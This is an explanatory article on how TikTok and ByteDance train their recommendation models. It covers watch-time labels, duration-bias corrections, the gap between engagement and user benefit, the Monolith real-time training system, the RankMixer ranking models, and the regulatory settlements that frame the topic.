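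Teenagers will also have a feed that does not use their viewing history. CBS News describes this feed as an option, while Attack of the Fanboy's *What the TikTok Alabama settlement changes for teens* reports that the attorney general's office lists it as the default. An option would leave the usual ranking in place for teenagers who never open the settings. The terms in these reports limit when the ranking operates and for whom, but do not require TikTok to change its weights or company metrics.

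The first payment is at least $100 million, and the total could reach $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, gives the exact amounts as $116.2 million up front and $183.8 million later. She considers TikTok's product commitments weaker than those in Meta's settlement a month earlier, and objects that such private deals let states obtain rules that the First Amendment might not allow them to pass as laws.

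TikTok admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which came three days before a trial that might have shown how the company weighed teenagers' time against its own growth. Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026) reports that TikTok has now settled every case that courts had selected for trial against it, including those of five young people and a Kentucky school district, so no jury has assessed the internal documents. At least 27 other states and Washington, D.C., had brought similar suits by the time of the settlement. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518* reports that Rhode Island also sued, on 23 November 2026. The state names the American joint venture as well, and alleges that TikTok keeps harmful design features because its revenue depends on keeping people engaged.

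## Watch time as a training signal

Each viewing in TikTok's logs supplies several labels, the correct answers against which training checks the model's predictions. Here are three ways someone might respond to a 30-second video:

| Label | Swipes after 24 seconds | Replays half of it, then likes it | Swipes after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 24 | 45 | 2 |
| Share of the video watched | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
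| Finished | no | yes | no |
| Skipped | no | no | yes |
| Liked | no | yes | no |
| Marked "Not interested" | no | no | no |

In its introduction to the recommender, TikTok says the reactions it predicts include finishing, skipping or liking a video, spending a certain amount of time on it, and choosing "Not interested". The Independent also names replays as a signal. According to TikTok (2023), finishing a longer video is a strong indicator of interest and gets more weight than weak indicators, such as the viewer and creator being in the same country.

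Some of these labels depend on a cutoff that engineers choose. Trinity's cutoff for a failed viewing is two seconds, while *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) sets the cutoff for a skip at three. The lack of a "Not interested" mark, in the last row of the table, is weak evidence that a viewer liked the video, because marking it takes a long press and a choice from a menu, and most people who dislike a video can just swipe.

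### A label for every video

YouTube's standard method for predicting watch time assumes that users choose from a page of thumbnails. It trains a model to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, weighting each clicked video by the seconds watched and each unclicked one by 1. If 1,000 thumbnails get 20 clicks and each click leads to 60 seconds of viewing, the weighted odds of a click are 1,200 to 980, or 1.22. This is close to the average watch time of 1.2 seconds per thumbnail only because clicks are rare.

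Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that every video in a full-screen feed has a watch time, so there are no unclicked videos to use as negatives. To try YouTube's method at Kuaishou, they had to label the shortest 60% of viewings as negatives. The remaining 40% were too many positives for the method's approximation to hold, and its predictions were off by 66 seconds on average, compared with 28 for a model that predicted seconds directly. YouTube's method still ranked videos slightly better than that model did.

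Likes are much rarer than watch times. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) say that watch time has become the standard proxy for interest because likes are so scarce, in a ByteDance paper titled *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*. In the test reported in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures*, a session originally averaged 28.5 videos. If a user likes one video in 50 (an invented rate), a session of that length yields 28 or 29 watch times and, more often than not, no likes.

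### Duration bias

Neither seconds watched nor the share watched gives a fair comparison between videos of different lengths. If someone finishes a ten-second joke and abandons a minute-long tutorial after 15 seconds, raw seconds favour the tutorial, 15 to 10. If they had watched 45 seconds of the tutorial, the share watched would favour the joke, 100% to 75%, though they may well have got more from the tutorial.

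A system that ranks by predicted watch time tends to show longer videos, which then make up more of the next model's training data. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou's recommendations shifted progressively towards long videos over 11 months, and they attribute this to the goal of maximising watch time. The shift alone doesn't prove that cause, since creators may also have uploaded longer videos or viewers may have come to like them more.

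Their correction compares each viewing with others of videos of similar length:

1. Sort the recorded viewings by video length and cut them into equal-sized groups. The version that Kuaishou tested live had 30.
2. Within each group, work out what share of viewings lasted no longer than the one in question. This share, the viewing's quantile, replaces seconds as the label.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict the quantile, with the video's length among its inputs.
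4. For a new candidate, predict the quantile and convert it back to seconds using the distribution for that video's group.

Suppose a full viewing of the joke is at least as long as 90% of viewings in its group (the other 10% include replays), while 15 seconds of the tutorial is at least as long as only 40% in its group. The labels are now 0.9 and 0.4, so the joke gets the higher one. Quantile labels also stop long viewings from dominating the training, because they all lie between 0 and 1. A model that learns from raw seconds can reduce its total error most by fitting the longest viewings.

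The fourth step partly undoes this by converting 0.9 back to 10 seconds and 0.4 back to 15, which puts the tutorial first again. Zhan and colleagues intend this because they regard the extra watch time that longer videos attract as a natural effect worth keeping. Their method makes the predictions more accurate, but Kuaishou still ranks by expected seconds of watch time.

On a dataset of 1.3 billion viewings, the average error fell from 28.2 to 26.5 seconds. The share of pairs of viewings that the model put in the right order rose from 68.4% to about 71.5%. Using much finer groups gave worse results than using 30, because each group then held too few viewings for a reliable distribution. In a live test, Kuaishou gave each method to 5% of its users, more than 15 million people, for 24 hours. Watch time was 0.746% higher than with direct prediction, compared with a typical improvement of about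 0.1% at the company. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. A one-day test can't show whether people came back more often, but Kuaishou adopted the method, and *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark.

### ByteDance's comparison

Besides length, a video's broad appeal and a user's viewing habits also distort watch time. A viral joke holds almost everyone's attention, and some people watch almost everything for a while. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each viewing with other users' viewings of the same video and with the same user's viewings of other videos of roughly similar length.

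Suppose a user watched a video for longer than 84% of its other viewers did, and for longer than in 69% of their own comparable viewings. On a standard bell curve, these positions are about 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations above the middle. The method adds them, divides by the square root of two, and converts the result, 1.06, back to a quantile of about 0.85, which is slightly higher than either of the original two.

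The first comparison gives every video an average label of one half, whether its viewers loved it or hated it, so an excellent video gets no credit for holding everyone's attention. The second comparison restores some of that credit, because a good video does well against each viewer's own history.

In a live test on a large short-video platform that the paper doesn't name, the engineers ranked videos by these relative scores. The combined version raised watch time by 0.32%, finished videos by 1.11% and active days by 0.029%, and reduced skips by 0.86%. The gain in active days is about three times the best result for a component of Trinity, though the baselines may differ. The results table has no confidence intervals. Using only the first comparison raised watch time by 0.06% but produced the largest increase in the number of videos watched.

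### When more viewing leaves the viewer worse off

All these corrections make watch time a better measure of how strongly a video holds someone's attention, but people can keep watching a video when they would rather be doing something else.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a viewer as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the current video appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

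Four quantities determine the outcome. The average video is worth v to the reflective self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. A session has two parts: an average of 1/(1 − q) videos that the reflective self wants, and then p/(1 − p) more that only the impulsive self wants. So:

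Expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the person stays away and watches nothing. With v at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the reflective self wants ten videos and gains half a point from each. Making the content more moreish then has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
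| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

A platform that maximises viewing will settle at 15 videos, where the person gets nothing from the visit. A slightly more moreish feed would make them quit. A session of 14 videos could give them a net benefit of 1 point, or of 7 if p stays at zero and the reflective self wants 14 videos. Even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness couldn't tell from session length which benefit it was providing.

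Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 times p in this example, the viewer's net benefit peaks at 6, when moreishness is 0.5 and the viewer watches 11 videos. Maximising engagement raises viewing to nearly 19 videos and reduces the net benefit to zero. Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit without any impulsive viewing, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. It is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

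The model's numbers aren't based on data, and nobody has measured p for TikTok. The model also ignores any effect of past viewing on later tastes. Its most useful implication is that a company that tracks only lost users would get no warning of a decline in benefit, since the person in the table keeps opening the app while the benefit falls from 5 almost to zero. Real users differ, and those who gain least will probably leave first, so retention is a partial check on a feed that optimizing for watch time alone would make worse.

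*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that suggest how slowly that check can work. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years, so a month-long A/B test would have favoured removing the measures.

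### Ranking by what people say they want

The European Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using watch time, and one alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this idea on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

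Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by engagement ranking slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The ranking's clearest failure was in politics, where people wanted its tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and its tweets were much angrier.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards opponents about the same. By contrast, a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own groups, defined by race or religion. Milli and colleagues may also have had few civil posts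 from opponents to show, because they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

More recent work on X (formerly Twitter) compares posts with users' answers to a survey of personal values. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values, Stanford (2026) reports, while posts from accounts people chose to follow reflected them, according to 404 Media. Both platforms differ greatly from TikTok. Their users mostly read text and choose whom to follow, and a reply to an infuriating post counts as engagement.

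Stated preferences also depend on the question. Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, while the X researchers asked about general values. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults divide a budget of coins among kinds of posts, and counted a gap when someone gave low-quality news one coin or none but engaged with it anyway. The same person could answer all three questions differently, and might answer each as the person they would like to be. The X researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by stated values, but one of them, Epstein, warns that the extension could do little more than echo people's tastes.

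The more practical problem is that a platform can survey only a small fraction of viewings, so it has to train a model to predict the other answers. At a workshop with staff from seven platforms, staff from one told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Accuracy also varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. Five of the seven platforms used these surveys anyway. Survey answers come from a random sample, whereas likes and "Not interested" marks come disproportionately from a few very active people.

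Kleinberg and colleagues propose a use for surveys that needs far fewer answers than ranking videos by predicted satisfaction. A platform could ask people how they feel after a session and compare the answers with how long they watched. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the feed is probably both valuable and very moreish, and the platform could help people stop sooner.

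## Monolith, ByteDance's real-time training system

ByteDance built Monolith to turn users' reactions into new model parameters within minutes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) described the system in *Monolith*, a paper for a workshop on online recommenders. They argue that recommenders need fast updates because a user may lose interest in a topic within a minute, whereas patterns in language barely change over centuries. A model trained on past behaviour therefore gets gradually worse at predicting current behaviour, a problem known as concept drift.

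### The Toutiao disclosure

ByteDance had publicly described its online training more than four years earlier. On 11 January 2018, its news app Toutiao held a meeting to explain its recommender to engineers from other internet companies. Shen (2018) reported that the internet regulator had punished Toutiao two weeks earlier for spreading pornography and publishing news without a proper licence, and that Toutiao was hiring 2,000 content reviewers. Cao Huanhuan, a senior engineer, told the meeting that his team constantly redesigned and monitored the models "instead of allowing the machine to make all the decisions".

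Cao also said that ByteDance trained most of its recommenders online, according to *Tik Tok Algorithm*, an English version of his talk by the blogger leehanchung (2020). Servers wrote users' actions to Kafka, software that stores a stream of records until other programs are ready to read them. Storm, a stream-processing program, turned the records into training examples, and the system updated the model from the latest ones. According to a summary by tianpan.co, the system collected data up to a threshold before each update. The main delay came from users, who might not react to a recommendation right away.

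Toutiao had started using Storm for a different job, updating users' interest tags. In 2014 it was recalculating the tags every day from two months of activity, and its computers could barely finish one day's batch. At the end of that year it began updating them as clicks came in, which cut processor time by 80%. It still recalculated age, gender and location daily, since these rarely change. The tags are inputs to the model, so this change made recommendations more current but did not update the model's parameters any sooner.

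The blogger only conjectured that TikTok used a similar design, but TechNode (2019) reported that ByteDance had replicated Toutiao's recommender in Douyin and TikTok. ByteDance had also begun selling recommendations to other companies through a platform called ByteAir. One person familiar with the system told TechNode that the original recommender was based on Google's Wide & Deep. Douyin's interactive demonstration still showed that design in 2026.

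### From a reaction to a training example

Monolith's data take much the same route as Toutiao's. When a user needs recommendations, a server generates the features the model will use, such as the user's ID, the video's ID and the time of day. It writes these features to one Kafka queue, and the user's actions, such as clicks and likes, go into another.

A program called the joiner then matches each action to the right features. It runs on Flink, a system for processing streams of data. The two queues don't deliver their records in the same order, so each request has a unique key that appears in both. For example, if the feature queue holds the user's and video's IDs under request 5821, and a like arrives with the same key, the joiner combines them into one training example. It writes each training example to a third Kafka queue.

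Storing the features at the time of the request also prevents the model from training on information it wouldn't have when making a prediction. If the joiner looked up a video's like count later, the count might include the like that the model was supposed to predict.

Some user actions arrive late, and Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who buys an item days after seeing it. The features for every request still waiting for an action would not fit in memory, so the joiner moves them to disk after a certain time. When an action arrives, the joiner looks for the matching features in memory first and then on disk.

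The absence of a like is harder to handle because it produces no record. At some point the system has to label the video "no like", and Liu and colleagues don't explain when that happens. If it waited an hour, every "no like" label would be at least an hour old, however often the system updated its parameters. Watch time doesn't have this problem because it is known as soon as the user swipes away.

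### Sampling the negatives and correcting the bias

Most recommendations don't lead to a like, a purchase or any other deliberate action. The joiner discards some of these negative examples before training so that they don't overwhelm the positive ones. This saves work but biases the model toward overestimating how common likes are.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 views end in a like, a rate of 1%. The joiner keeps all 1,000 positives but only a tenth of the 99,000 negatives, or 9,900, so likes make up 9.2% of the training data. At the earlier example's weight of 10 points per like, the likes term in the leaked TikTok formula would be worth 0.92 points for an average video instead of 0.10, and likes would count for too much relative to watch time.

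Monolith corrects this when it makes predictions for users. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a predicted chance of 9.2% means odds of about 0.101. Because the joiner kept one negative in ten, the true odds are a tenth of that, 0.0101, which is a probability of 1%. Engineers usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, where dividing by ten means subtracting 2.30, so they call the adjustment a log-odds correction.

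### Batch and online training from the same queue

Monolith can train on the finished examples in two ways. In batch training, it saves them to a large file store and trains on them when enough have accumulated. Monolith uses batch training when engineers change the model's design and need to train the new version on historical data, which it goes through only once. After the new version starts serving users, Monolith switches to online training and takes examples directly from the queue.

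The training itself uses two kinds of machine, in an arrangement from Google's TensorFlow software. Parameter servers store the embeddings and the dense weights. Workers do the calculations. For each small group of examples, a worker does the following:

1. It sends the feature IDs to the training parameter servers and gets the matching embeddings back.
2. It predicts the reactions and compares them with what the users did.
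3. It works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and sends those corrections to the servers, which apply them.

A separate set of machines, the serving parameter servers, holds the copy of the model that produces recommendations.

### Why two videos can end up with the same embedding

Monolith identifies users, videos and other items by ID numbers. The production model that Liu and colleagues tested allowed 2⁴⁸ possible IDs, or about 281 trillion. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each takes about 4 kilobytes, so reserving space for an embedding for each possible ID would require more than a million terabytes.

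Many recommenders avoid this by using a table with a fixed number of rows and a hash function, a rule that turns any ID into a row number. With 1,000 rows, the rule might be to take the last three digits. Videos 7719 and 52719 would then both use row 719 and share one embedding. If the first is a cooking clip with a million views and the second a football clip with ten, the embedding will describe cooking, and the model will recommend the football clip to people who like recipes. Engineers who accept such collisions often assume that all IDs occur about equally often and that sharing rows does little harm. Liu and colleagues object that activity is concentrated in a small group of users and items.

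The production model previously built each embedding from two parts. It divided the ID by 2²⁴, looked up one vector for the quotient and another for the remainder, and added them. Two tables of 2²⁴ rows each, about 34 million rows in total, could then give every ID its own pair of vectors.

These embeddings still aren't independent of one another. With 100 in place of 2²⁴, videos 7719 and 7742 share the quotient 77 and have remainders 19 and 42. Training on either video changes the vector for 77, and therefore the other video's embedding. The embeddings of 7719 and 7842 must also add up to the same total as those of 7742 and 7819, whatever the four videos are about.

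### Cuckoo hashing

Monolith uses cuckoo hashing to give each stored ID its own embedding. There are two tables, each with its own hash function, and every ID has one possible slot in each. A slot stores both the ID and its embedding. A new ID always takes its slot in table 0. If another ID is already there, that ID moves to its slot in table 1. Any ID displaced from table 1 moves back to its slot in table 0.

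In this small example, the slot in table 0 is the ID's last digit and the slot in table 1 is its first digit:

| New ID | What happens | Table 0 afterwards | Table 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Slot 7 is free | 27 in slot 7 | empty |
| 47 | 47 pushes out 27 | 47 in slot 7 | 27 in slot 2 |
| 25 | Slot 5 is free | 25 in slot 5, 47 in slot 7 | 27 in slot 2 |
| 65 | 65 pushes out 25, which pushes out 27, which pushes out 47 | 65 in slot 5, 27 in slot 7 | 25 in slot 2, 47 in slot 4 |

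All four IDs keep their own embeddings, although their last digits clash. Looking one up is quick because it can only be in one of two places. To find 47, the system checks slot 7 in table 0, finds 27 there, and goes to slot 4 in table 1. Adding an ID occasionally sets off a long chain of moves. If the chain loops, the system has to rebuild the tables with different hash functions.

Monolith's table can also grow as new users and videos appear, unlike a fixed-size table. In tests, Liu and colleagues got more accurate predictions with it than with tables that allowed collisions.

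### Filtering rare and stale IDs

An embedding table that stored every new ID would soon run out of memory. Popular IDs may occur millions of times, while unpopular ones may occur fewer than ten times, which is too few to learn a useful embedding. Monolith therefore counts how often each ID occurs and adds it to the table only when the count exceeds a threshold, which engineers set separately for each model. A probabilistic filter also saves memory.

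The threshold limits how quickly the model can learn about a new upload. Until enough records mention the video, it has no embedding of its own, and the model has to rely on other features, such as its creator or topic. Online training can start to capture the video's particular appeal only after that. Liu and colleagues don't give the threshold, so it could be ten viewings or several hundred.

IDs also expire after a period without activity. Inactive IDs may belong to users who have left or videos that are out of date, and the engineers found that these IDs rarely contributed to current predictions. The engineers can set a different period for each table, since some features stay informative longer than others. A user who returned after the limit would start with a new embedding, even if the app still had their viewing history.

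### What moves every minute and what moves once a day

ByteDance's production models usually took up several terabytes, mostly embeddings. Copying a whole model to the serving parameter servers would strain the network. The servers would also need room for both the old and new versions, because recommendations can't stop during the transfer.

Monolith instead keeps a list of the IDs whose embeddings have changed since the last transfer. If someone watches a cooking video between two transfers and the system trains on that view, the list will include the IDs of that user and that video. At the next transfer, the system sends only the embeddings for the listed IDs, then starts a new list. Liu and colleagues describe the interval between transfers as "minute-level" without giving an exact figure.

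They illustrate the saving with 100,000 changed embeddings a minute, each with 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes:

100,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 409.6 million bytes, or about 400 MB a minute

An update of 400 MB a minute is about one ten-thousandth of a four-terabyte model. Sending it requires a connection of roughly 7 MB a second, while sending the whole model every minute would require 67 GB a second.

A feed the size of TikTok's would send more data. Ten million people watching at once could change ten million user embeddings a minute, or about 41 GB at this embedding size, not counting video embeddings. That would be only about 1% of a four-terabyte model, and the system could split the update among many servers.

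The system sends the dense weights only once a day, when traffic is lowest, for example at midnight. Liu and colleagues explain that these weights change slowly because each training adjustment partly follows a running average of earlier corrections. Every example affects the dense weights, so their average reflects an enormous amount of data, and a few minutes of new reactions barely shift it. An embedding changes only when its own user or video comes up, and can change a lot in a short time.

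By late evening, the serving copy therefore combines embeddings minutes old with dense weights from the night before. The training copy has been adjusting both together all day, so the serving copy's embeddings and dense weights no longer match exactly. Suppose a prediction is a dense weight multiplied by an embedding value of 0.72. If the weight has risen from 1.00 to 1.01 since the night before, the training copy gets 0.727 and the serving copy still gets 0.720. The engineers saw no obvious loss from such differences.

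Because of this split, training can update the serving copy's information about a particular person or video within minutes, but the copy's general rules for combining that information stay fixed until the next daily transfer. This limit matters for whether faster updates make the system better at steering people.

### When a server fails

If a training parameter server fails, its latest parameters are lost. Monolith limits the loss by saving a snapshot of all these servers once a day. More frequent snapshots would reduce the loss further, but each one requires copying several terabytes.

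Liu and colleagues had expected to need frequent snapshots to match the minute-level updates, and were surprised to find almost no loss of accuracy with daily ones. They explain this with an example:

- The model's parameters are spread over 1,000 servers, and each server has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. This makes 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 failures a day, or one every ten days.
- The app has 15 million daily users, so each server holds the embeddings of about 15,000 of them.
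- Every ten days, on average, a day's updates for 15,000 users are lost. Averaged over all days, this affects 0.01% of users a day.

A server that fails loses at most a day of updates. If it fails at noon after a midnight snapshot, it loses twelve hours. The loss has little effect on the dense weights because they change slowly and each server holds only a thousandth of them.

The calculation leaves out videos. If their embeddings are spread just as evenly, the failed server holds about one in a thousand of them. Any of those videos uploaded that day would be missing from the snapshot, and the training copy would have to learn their embeddings from scratch. Most users would still find this hard to notice among all the other videos in the feed.

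This result is consistent with the case for fast updates, because a system can tolerate day-old parameters for one user in a thousand even if using them for everyone would noticeably reduce its accuracy.

### How far the paper applies to TikTok

Liu and colleagues mention short-video ranking as an example of a business that needs current feedback, but they do not document the For You feed. The only product they name is BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance sells to other companies. They tested online training with live users on an advertising model. They tested the new table live on an unnamed recommender with about 1,000 embedding tables and separate parts for predicting different kinds of behaviour. That design resembles TikTok's ranking model, but it would also fit many other apps.

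The Next Platform, a trade publication, called Monolith's use in TikTok "not confirmed" but quoted ByteDance as saying that the system ran on some of the company's most important products. TikTok would be an obvious candidate because its feed is large and constantly receives new videos. Together with TechNode's report about the Toutiao system, this makes it likely that TikTok's feed uses Monolith or something similar, but the exact intervals, thresholds and share of traffic are unknown.

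ByteDance has also published Monolith's code. As of late November 2024, nobody had updated it for more than a year, according to the index Ecosyste.ms. The code is a general tool for building recommenders, so it doesn't show which reactions TikTok's models predict or how the company weights them.

Online training may also have been less widespread within ByteDance than Cao's talk suggested. *Bytedance deep learning batch flow integrated training practice* (毛, 2023), a conference abstract from August 2023, describes the company as exploring real-time training on top of offline updates for more and more of its models. The abstract covers machine learning at ByteDance generally, so it may include models not used for recommendations. Kafka still supplied the live data for training.

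### The larger ranking models of 2025 and 2026

ByteDance's more recent papers concentrate on the dense part of the model. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking model that the company had rolled out to all traffic in Douyin's main feed. The model has 1.1 billion dense parameters, compared with 15.8 million in its predecessor. Among other things, it predicts whether a user will finish a video or quickly skip it. Douyin's 2026 demonstration, which uses a Wide & Deep model, is therefore at best a simplified picture of the real feed.

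RankMixer sorts more than 300 features into groups with related meanings, such as facts about the user or the video, and turns them into 32 lists of numbers called tokens. It then mixes the tokens by swapping pieces between them. With three tokens of three pieces each, the mixing works like this:

| Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|
| a₁ a₂ a₃ | a₁ b₁ c₁ |
| b₁ b₂ b₃ | a₂ b₂ c₂ |
| c₁ c₂ c₃ | a₃ b₃ c₃ |

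Each new token contains a piece of every old one, so the model can relate facts about the user to facts about the video. Exchanging these pieces requires no learned parameters. A separate small neural network then processes each token, which keeps the most common features from dominating rarer ones. RankMixer performs both steps twice and averages the results before making its predictions.

The larger model needs about 20 times as much arithmetic as the old design, yet it responds slightly faster, in 14.3 milliseconds instead of 14.5. The old design used only 4.5% of the hardware's computing capacity because the processors spent most of their time waiting for data. RankMixer uses 44.6%, about ten times as much, and computing with less precise numbers doubles the hardware's speed. Together, these gains offset the extra arithmetic.

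Over eight months of testing, RankMixer raised active days by 0.29% and time in the app by 1.08%. Among Douyin's least active users, active days rose by 1.74%. The overall gain in active days is about 30 times the largest gain from any Trinity component, although the two projects started from different baselines. RankMixer's gain came from a larger, better-designed network, not from faster updates.

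Zhu and colleagues also treat sparse and dense parameters differently, but they do so when coordinating machines during training, whereas Monolith does so when it transfers parameters. Each machine updates embeddings as soon as it finishes its calculations, without waiting for the others. This is fairly safe because two machines rarely work on the same user or video at the same moment. But all the machines use the same dense weights, so they combine their corrections and update those weights together. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often new parameters reach the servers that rank videos for users.

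Frequent transfers would take more bandwidth now that the dense part has grown. At 4 bytes each, the old model's dense weights take up about 63 MB, so sending a copy every minute would add little to Monolith's 400 MB of embeddings. RankMixer's dense weights take up 4.4 GB. ByteDance may have kept the daily schedule for this reason, or found a more efficient way to send the weights more often.

*TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RankMixer's successor, which corrects a flaw in the mixing step. RankMixer adds each new token to the old one in the same position, so in the table above it would add b₁ to a₂, although the two represent different things. TokenMixer-Large returns the pieces to their original places before adding them. This and other changes allow the model to have more layers and up to 7 billion dense parameters in live use. Its largest e-commerce version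 for live users has 4.6 billion parameters, and activating only half of them for each prediction gave the same accuracy as activating them all.

ByteDance has introduced the new model in Douyin's advertising, live shopping and other live streams. It raised shopping orders by 1.66% and payments in other live streams by 1.4%. Jiang and colleagues do not report using it to rank ordinary videos in the main feed.

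They also found that larger models need data from a longer period. A live-streaming model enlarged from 30 million to 90 million parameters needed 14 days of data before its accuracy levelled off, while one enlarged from 500 million to 2 billion needed 60 days. The general rules of such a large model depend on months of earlier behaviour, even if new reactions reach it within minutes.

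## How much faster updates improve predictions

Liu and colleagues tested online training twice, once by replaying old advertising data and once on a live advertising model at ByteDance. Neither test involved a video feed.

### Replaying a week of advertising data

The replay used a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, which records seven days of adverts in order and whether people clicked on them. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the first five days in the ordinary batch way, then treated the last two days as if they were arriving live. They cut those two days into consecutive pieces and did the following for each one:

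1. Copy the latest parameters from the training model to the serving model.
2. Have the serving model predict the clicks in the new piece, and record its AUC.
3. Train the training model on that piece.

The serving model therefore never made predictions about data it had already trained on. Cutting the two days into 10, 50 or 100 pieces imitated updates about every five hours, every hour or every 30 minutes. The engineers scored a model without online training on the same pieces. These are the average AUCs, multiplied by 100:

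| Interval | Online training | Batch training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

The batch model put about 7,943 of every 10,000 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked advert in the right order (an AUC of 79.43%). Updating every five hours raised this to 7,966, about two thirds of the total gain, and updating every 30 minutes raised it to 7,980. Only two of those last 14 pairs came from shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes. The batch model's result also varies by two pairs between the intervals tested, though the interval shouldn't affect it, so going from one hour to 30 minutes may have gained nothing.

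The batch model apparently stayed unchanged for the two days. A model retrained every night would be more up to date, so online training would outperform it by less.

The shortest interval in the table is 30 minutes, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, and ByteDance updates its production models about every minute. Cutting the interval from five hours to one gained 0.03 points per hour removed, and cutting it from one hour to 30 minutes gained 0.02 points, or 0.04 per hour. If those rates held, going from 30 minutes to one minute would add roughly another 0.015 to 0.02 points. The gain might be larger for a video feed, since so many of its videos are new. It might also be smaller in production, because Monolith sends the dense weights only once a day, whereas the replay copied all the parameters at every update.

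### The live test

In the live test, Liu and colleagues compared online and batch training on one of ByteDance's advertising models for a week. Online training performed better every day. Its daily "AUC improvement" ranged from 14.0% to 18.1% and averaged 16.0%, but the paper doesn't define this percentage or give the AUCs used to calculate it.

A 16% gain in raw AUC would be far larger than the gain in the Criteo result, where online training raised AUC by at most 0.37 points, or about 0.5% of its starting value. If the live batch model had an AUC of 0.79, similar to the one in the replay, a 16% increase would take it to 0.92. Updating the same kind of model more often would then have cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from 21% to 8%. Engineers in this field value much smaller gains. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen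 and colleagues, 2025) cites industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

The percentage may instead refer to the part of the AUC above 0.5, the level of chance. A weak model with an AUC of 0.60 would then improve only to 0.616. But the Criteo gain is just 1.3% by this measure, so the live result would still be about 13 times as large. That could be because the live model had to handle many new adverts, or because the batch version was badly out of date. The test is good evidence that online training helped this model, but not of how much it helped.

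Liu and colleagues tested Monolith's collision-free embedding table separately. Using 25 million film ratings, they compared it with a table in which collisions reduced the number of distinct user embeddings by 7.7% and film embeddings by 2.9%. The collision-free model was more accurate from the first pass through the data and remained so over ten passes. It also performed better on a live recommender for almost two weeks, during which the AUC fluctuated between roughly 0.77 and 0.79. They report no comparison of online and batch training on that recommender.

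### Three ways to react quickly

Suppose someone watches two chess videos to the end at eight in the evening. The feed could show more chess within minutes in any of these ways:

- The app adds the two viewings to the history that the ranking model uses as input. The model's parameters stay the same.
- The retrieval index takes in a chess video uploaded at ten to eight, which gives the ranking model a new candidate to score.
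- Training adjusts the embeddings of the user and the two videos, and the system transfers the new values to the serving copy.

Only the last of these is online training, but companies have published tests of all three.

### Recent actions as inputs

Kuaishou reacts to every swipe by running a small ranking model on the phone. *Real-time Short Video Recommendation on Mobile Devices* (Gong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the app used to fetch six videos at a time and show them in a fixed order. Users' reactions could take tens of seconds to several minutes to become usable on the servers. In the new system, the server sends nine videos and the phone re-ranks the remaining ones after each swipe. Once the user has watched six, the app discards the other three and fetches nine more.

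The phone's model has 1.32 million parameters and takes up less than 6 megabytes. It uses the server's predictions, the videos the user has just watched, their reactions to them, and other information such as network quality. In one case, a user had reacted positively to five of the last eight videos, including two in the "kids" category. For another video in that category, which the user went on to like, the server predicted a 4.9% chance of a like and the phone's model predicted 59.2%.

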